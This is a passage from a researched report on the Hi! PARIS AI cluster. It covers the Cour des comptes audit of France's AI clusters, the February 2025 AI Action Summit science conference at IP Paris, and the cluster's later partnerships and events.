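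Inria therefore steers all nine clusters while being a member of at least five, including Hi! PARIS. The court cites Inria's part in monitoring and evaluating the clusters as an example of how hard it is to divide roles and share information among the bodies involved, though it does not call Inria's two roles a conflict of interest. An independent evaluation would avoid the problem, and ANR is better placed to provide one because it has no research teams of its own in the clusters. However, the court wants ANR to focus gradually on open calls in which researchers choose their own subjects, which would leave more of the steering to Inria.

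In 2023 the court asked the state to clarify the status of its AI centres, and it now credits the AI Cluster label with giving them a single status. It also approves of the clusters' central role for universities and of the decision to fund teaching together with research. Hi! PARIS gained more from the common status than any other centre, because it had been outside the labelled group and now has one of the group's largest grants.

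### Training targets and the results due in 2026

The nine clusters plan to train 101,600 people in 2030, up from 39,200 in 2023. Most of the growth would come from bachelor's students, whose numbers would rise from 9,000 to 34,000, and master's students, whose numbers would rise from 21,000 to 45,000. Continuing education would grow from 7,000 people to 19,000, and doctoral students from 2,200 to only 3,600.

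The court does not break these targets down by cluster. Overall, the numbers would grow 2.6-fold, so the doubling of AI graduates that Hi! PARIS promised to contribute to would be slower than the growth the group as a whole is aiming for. The 2030 date may also be left over from the original plan. ANR had asked bidders to project their indicators seven years ahead, when it expected to fund seven-year projects, and 2030 is seven years after the reference year. The state now funds only five years, and the court does not mention any matching reduction in the targets.

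Teaching nearly four times as many bachelor's students will require more permanent teachers, but the grants pay mainly for temporary staff. The state planned a partial remedy called AI Faculty France, a €40 million programme of research chairs for institutions that created permanent posts. By mid-2025 it had committed none of the money and had postponed the programme to the strategy's third phase. The court recommends that the state go further by setting targets for permanent AI staff at each university, research body and engineering school, and by putting long-term AI funding into their regular performance contracts.

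For Hi! PARIS, such contracts would have to extend to its member institutions. IP Paris' *Organigramme en 2026* (2026) lists the centre among the group's interdisciplinary centres, separately from the ten academic departments, one of which covers computer science, data and AI. Hi! PARIS had more than 250 professors and researchers when it won the grant, but many of them were employed by its member institutions. Since the award, IP Paris and HEC have appointed Vincent Rapp as its executive director, aiming, according to IP Paris, to make it a key player in AI in Europe and beyond.

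ANR was due to measure the clusters' first results in 2026, but as of early December none appear to be public for Hi! PARIS or the other clusters. The agency has some power to act on its findings. It pays up to 90% of each grant in yearly advances and withholds the rest until it has approved the final reports. If a project falls well behind schedule, the state can suspend payments or demand money back.

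## The February 2025 AI Action Summit and what followed for Hi! PARIS

On 10 and 11 February 2025, France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris, where representatives of more than 100 countries discussed public-interest AI, work, innovation, trust and global governance. According to the Cour des comptes, about 60 countries adopted the summit's declaration, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

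Hi! PARIS's part in the summit came a few days before the main event. The official calendar in France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit* (2025) begins with a science conference on 6 and 7 February at IP Paris, which coordinates the Hi! PARIS cluster. A weekend of cultural events followed, and then the summit.

### The science days

The conference, "AI, Science and Society", took place at École polytechnique in Palaiseau. IP Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025) reports 94 speakers and more than 3,800 participants. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, opened the conference with the presidents of IP Paris and École polytechnique, and three ministers attended.

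The first day was mostly about the technology, with symposiums on generative AI, foundation models, large language models and trustworthy AI. The second day covered sustainability, mathematics, health and education, and ended with talks on AI's effects on democracy and the economy.

Dawn's *Scientists’ conference kicks off global AI summit in Paris* (2025) reports that Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley and Inria, described claims by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as "hype and hysteria". The two had said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would surpass humans in every area, was close. Both were due at the summit, but the 20 speakers presented on the conference's website, IP Paris' *AI, Science and Society*, include nobody from either company. Meta, Google DeepMind and IBM all had speakers at the conference.

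IP Paris reported a consensus that AGI did not exist and might never exist in its classical definition. The second half of that probably overstates the agreement, since Jordan himself said that AGI "will happen someday". The speakers whose views were reported agreed more clearly that language models alone would not get there, but they disagreed about what should replace or supplement them:

- Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wanted systems that learn how the world works from sensory input, as babies do. He argued that a four-year-old has taken in more data through sight than the largest language models have from text.
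- Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen wanted hybrid systems that use principles of cause and effect.
- Jordan objected to the goal itself. He wanted researchers to stop trying to build one superior intelligence and to design markets and other systems in which many people and machines interact.

According to HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, LeCun went furthest, calling on researchers to abandon both generative models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Models built with both have since become far more capable, so that advice looks worse now than it did then. His narrower claim, that text alone will never produce human-level intelligence, is harder to test because leading models no longer train on text alone.

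Views on regulation also differed. Jordan argued that governments should regulate a system's equilibria, meaning the outcomes after people, companies and algorithms have adapted to each other, rather than the underlying algorithms. The Harvard political philosopher Danielle Allen rejected purely technocratic or capitalist models of governance and wanted AI that strengthens democracy. Most of the scientists favoured open-source models, partly to stop a few large companies from gaining too much power. LeCun, whose employer gave away its Llama models, feared that rivalry between states would lead governments to ban such releases.

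Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford said economic growth would depend on education and public investment as well as technology. Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France was more optimistic and expected AI to speed up innovation itself, for example in the discovery of new materials.

### Trust and risk at the conference

The symposium on trustworthy AI dealt mainly with systems already in use. In École polytechnique's *AI Summit* (2025), an account of the session, Jean-Michel Loubes of Inria describes an algorithm that recommended jobs based on short biographies. When the pronouns changed from masculine to feminine, it recommended nurse instead of surgeon.

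Moritz Hardt, also of the Max Planck Society, spoke about predictions that change what they predict. YouTube recommends videos by estimating how long a user will watch them. Users tend to click on the first video recommended, which makes the estimate come true. A navigation app can make its own prediction wrong by sending so many drivers down a clear road that the road fills up.

Aymeric Dieuleveut, a professor at École polytechnique, presented federated learning, a method of training a model while users' data stay on their own devices. His team studies decentralised versions and how these could withstand a participant who disrupts the training. Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton raised the political question of who decides how far people should trust AI and whose trust matters.

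Larger risks received less attention at the conference. The programme for the second afternoon included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, one of the best-known scientists to warn that advanced AI could escape human control. Neither IP Paris nor HEC mentioned his talk in its account of the conference, though IP Paris quoted Allen's call to "go beyond mere AI safety". The summit as a whole had a similar emphasis. The Finnish research institute HIIT, which sent participants to both events, wrote that the summit's organisers had wanted to focus on positive actions instead of gloomy, risk-centred views.

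### What Hi! PARIS did

The institutions involved give different accounts of who ran the conference. HEC wrote that Hi! PARIS organised it. Fabien Le Voyer, director of Inria's AI programme, said in Inria Chile's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) that IP Paris organised it "through" Hi! PARIS. Inria Chile's *The AI Action Summit kicks off in Paris* (2025) presents Inria as co-organiser with IP Paris, while École polytechnique names only IP Paris. IP Paris' announcement, *AI Action Summit Conference*, lists IP Paris as host and says Hi! PARIS "supported" the event.

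Le Voyer's version is the most convincing because it reconciles most of the others. Hi! PARIS is one of IP Paris's interdisciplinary centres, so IP Paris could organise a conference through it and still appear as the organiser. It is less clear what the support consisted of. None of these institutions gives a budget for the conference or the cluster's share of it, so it is unknown whether any of the cluster's €70 million was spent on it. The conference website names a chief organiser, three colleagues and a working group of 21 doctoral students, but not their employers.

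The link through people is easier to establish. Éric Moulines, who had led the Hi! PARIS bid, was local chair of IP Paris' *AI, Science and Society* conference, and Jordan was general chair. Moulines is the only member from Hi! PARIS on the website's list of the ten-person scientific committee. PR[AI]RIE-PSAI had three members, including Jordan, DATAIA had two, and MIAI had one. The other three came from outside the clusters or were listed without one.

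Jordan had ties to the two largest Paris clusters. He represented PR[AI]RIE-PSAI on the committee and, according to HEC Paris, sat on Hi! PARIS's scientific advisory board. In 2018 he was on the jury that assessed bids for the first AI institutes. Hi! PARIS therefore seems to have been important as a local organiser, while it shared the scientific direction with other clusters, especially PR[AI]RIE-PSAI.

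There is no record of a separate Hi! PARIS or HEC event during the week, or of any contribution by the centre to the summit's declaration. More than 800 people took part in contact groups to prepare the summit from the summer of 2024. Some of the centre's researchers may have been among them, but there is no evidence that they were.

IP Paris wrote that the conference had laid the groundwork for thinking that would influence public policy. The conference ended on a Friday evening, leaving little time to influence the summit, which opened the following Monday. None of the organisers mentioned joint recommendations from the scientists. The conference also came too late to shape the third phase of the national AI strategy, which the government announced after a ministerial meeting on 6 February, the day the conference opened.

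### The other clusters during the week

Inria presented all nine clusters during the science days and encouraged them to hold public events the following weekend. 3IA Côte d'Azur's plans are the best documented. Its *AI Action Summit 2025* (2025) lists the cluster's scientific director, Nicholas Ayache, as a speaker at the health symposium in Palaiseau, where three other chairholders from the cluster displayed posters. On 8 February the cluster was a partner in a free day of workshops and demonstrations at Sophia Antipolis, near Nice. Ayache and his deputy, Serena Villata, were then due at the summit's business day in Paris on 11 February.

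From 13 to 15 February, 3IA Côte d'Azur planned to share a stand with the other three former 3IA institutes, ANITI, MIAI and PR[AI]RIE-PSAI, at an AI trade fair in Cannes accredited by the summit's organisers. The state had announced a common label for all nine clusters nine months earlier, but these four were still appearing together without Hi! PARIS. However, Hi! PARIS had the more prominent role that week because the main scientific event was on its campus.

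### What the third phase offers the clusters

The third phase of the strategy has four priorities: computing infrastructure, talent, wider use of AI and trustworthy AI. AI Faculty France, a €40 million programme of chairs postponed from the second phase, is the only measure listed by the Cour des comptes that is aimed at the clusters by name. It is now part of Choose France for Science, a plan to attract researchers from abroad. When the court reported in November 2025, the state had still not chosen an agency to run the programme.

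The chairs are meant to encourage permanent posts, which Hi! PARIS's grant cannot pay for, but the funding for the chairs is small. If the nine clusters shared it equally, Hi! PARIS would receive about €4.4 million, or 6% of its existing grant, and its schools would still have to fund the permanent posts.

Other measures could benefit the centre indirectly. The state plans to spend €100 million on "Pionniers de l'IA", a programme run by Inria and the public investment bank Bpifrance for joint projects between public researchers and companies. The July 2025 plan "Osez l'IA" ("Dare to use AI") aims to train 15 million working people by 2030. HEC and the engineering schools already teach managers and engineers, so they are well placed to compete for some of this work, but neither measure reserves money for the clusters.

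The court's wider concern is that the third phase has too little money. The state committed about €250 million a year in the first phase and €280 million in the second, and the court found that the funding announced for the third was far lower. It warned against treating research and higher education in AI as complete. The state had also launched the new phase without thoroughly evaluating the first two. An evaluation of the clusters would have been premature, since their funding had begun only three months earlier, but that did not justify skipping one for the 3IA institutes.

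### Inesia, the evaluation institute

The state launched Inesia, its national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, on 31 January 2025, just before the summit. LNE (2025), the national testing laboratory, lists itself as one of four members, with Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, the state's centre of expertise on digital regulation. Inesia is a joint programme and has no legal personality.

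It is France's contribution to the international network of AI safety institutes, but Le Voyer said its scope was wider than advanced models. It is meant to develop tests for all systems subject to EU AI Act requirements such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. It also supports the regulator and compares models' performance, including in French.

There is no record of a formal tie between Inesia and Hi! PARIS. Inria belongs to both and leads Inesia's research programme, so the centre's researchers could contribute to the programme through Inria. Le Voyer said that academics from universities and other research organisations had already helped design it, but he did not name them. Hi! PARIS has a research area on trusted AI, and work such as Dieuleveut's on disrupted training would be relevant to testing robustness.

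### Oxford and Cambridge

The centre's clearest gain in 2025 was an international partnership. On 9 July, during Macron's state visit to the United Kingdom, IP Paris, HEC and Université Paris-Saclay launched an AI initiative with the universities of Oxford and Cambridge. They called it the Entente CordIAle, after the Franco-British agreements of 1904, capitalising the French initials for AI. The universities went ahead even though the British government had not signed the Paris declaration five months earlier.

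The partners want to exchange students and staff, hold joint scientific events, supervise doctoral students together, apply jointly for research funding and work with companies. They also want to support cooperation between the two countries on technological sovereignty. According to IP Paris' *Entente CordIAle Paris-Saclay* (2025), the partnership "builds on Hi! PARIS". The €70 million over five years mentioned in the announcement is the centre's existing cluster grant. The announcement gives no budget for the partnership itself and no target for the number of exchanges or joint projects.

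On the French side, the agreement reunites HEC and several IP Paris schools with Université Paris-Saclay, their former partner in DATAIA. IP Paris presents Hi! PARIS as the basis of the new partnership and does not mention DATAIA, although Université Paris-Saclay is an equal signatory.

A first sign of cooperation may have come on 25 November 2025, when Hi! PARIS held an academic session at Artefact's *Adopt AI Grand Palais 2025*, a business event at the summit's venue. The programme lists a keynote by Lionel Tarassenko of Oxford on whether sovereign AI has a European dimension, but does not link his talk to the partnership, so he may simply have been an invited speaker. The heads of IP Paris, Inria and the Swiss university EPFL then discussed whether European research was keeping pace with the rest of the world.

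### One year on

To mark the summit's first anniversary, IP Paris and Université PSL, with HEC, planned an afternoon event at the Collège de France in Paris for 9 February 2026, shortly before the next summit in the series, in New Delhi. The clusters Hi! PARIS and PR[AI]RIE-PSAI were to take part, along with the AI and Society Institute.

The programme in IP Paris' *AI in Paris* (2026) lists six scientific talks, three by researchers from PSL and three by researchers from IP Paris. The HEC researcher on the programme, Antonin Bergeaud, was to join a round table on AI governance with Clara Chappaz, France's ambassador for digital affairs and AI. Chappaz had attended the science days as a minister. Bouverot was to introduce the round table, and the research minister, Philippe Baptiste, was to close the afternoon.

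The event was much smaller than the science days, but the two clusters had more equal roles in it. By then Jamal Atif, one of the PR[AI]RIE-PSAI members of the 2025 scientific committee, had moved to IP Paris as vice-president for research and innovation.
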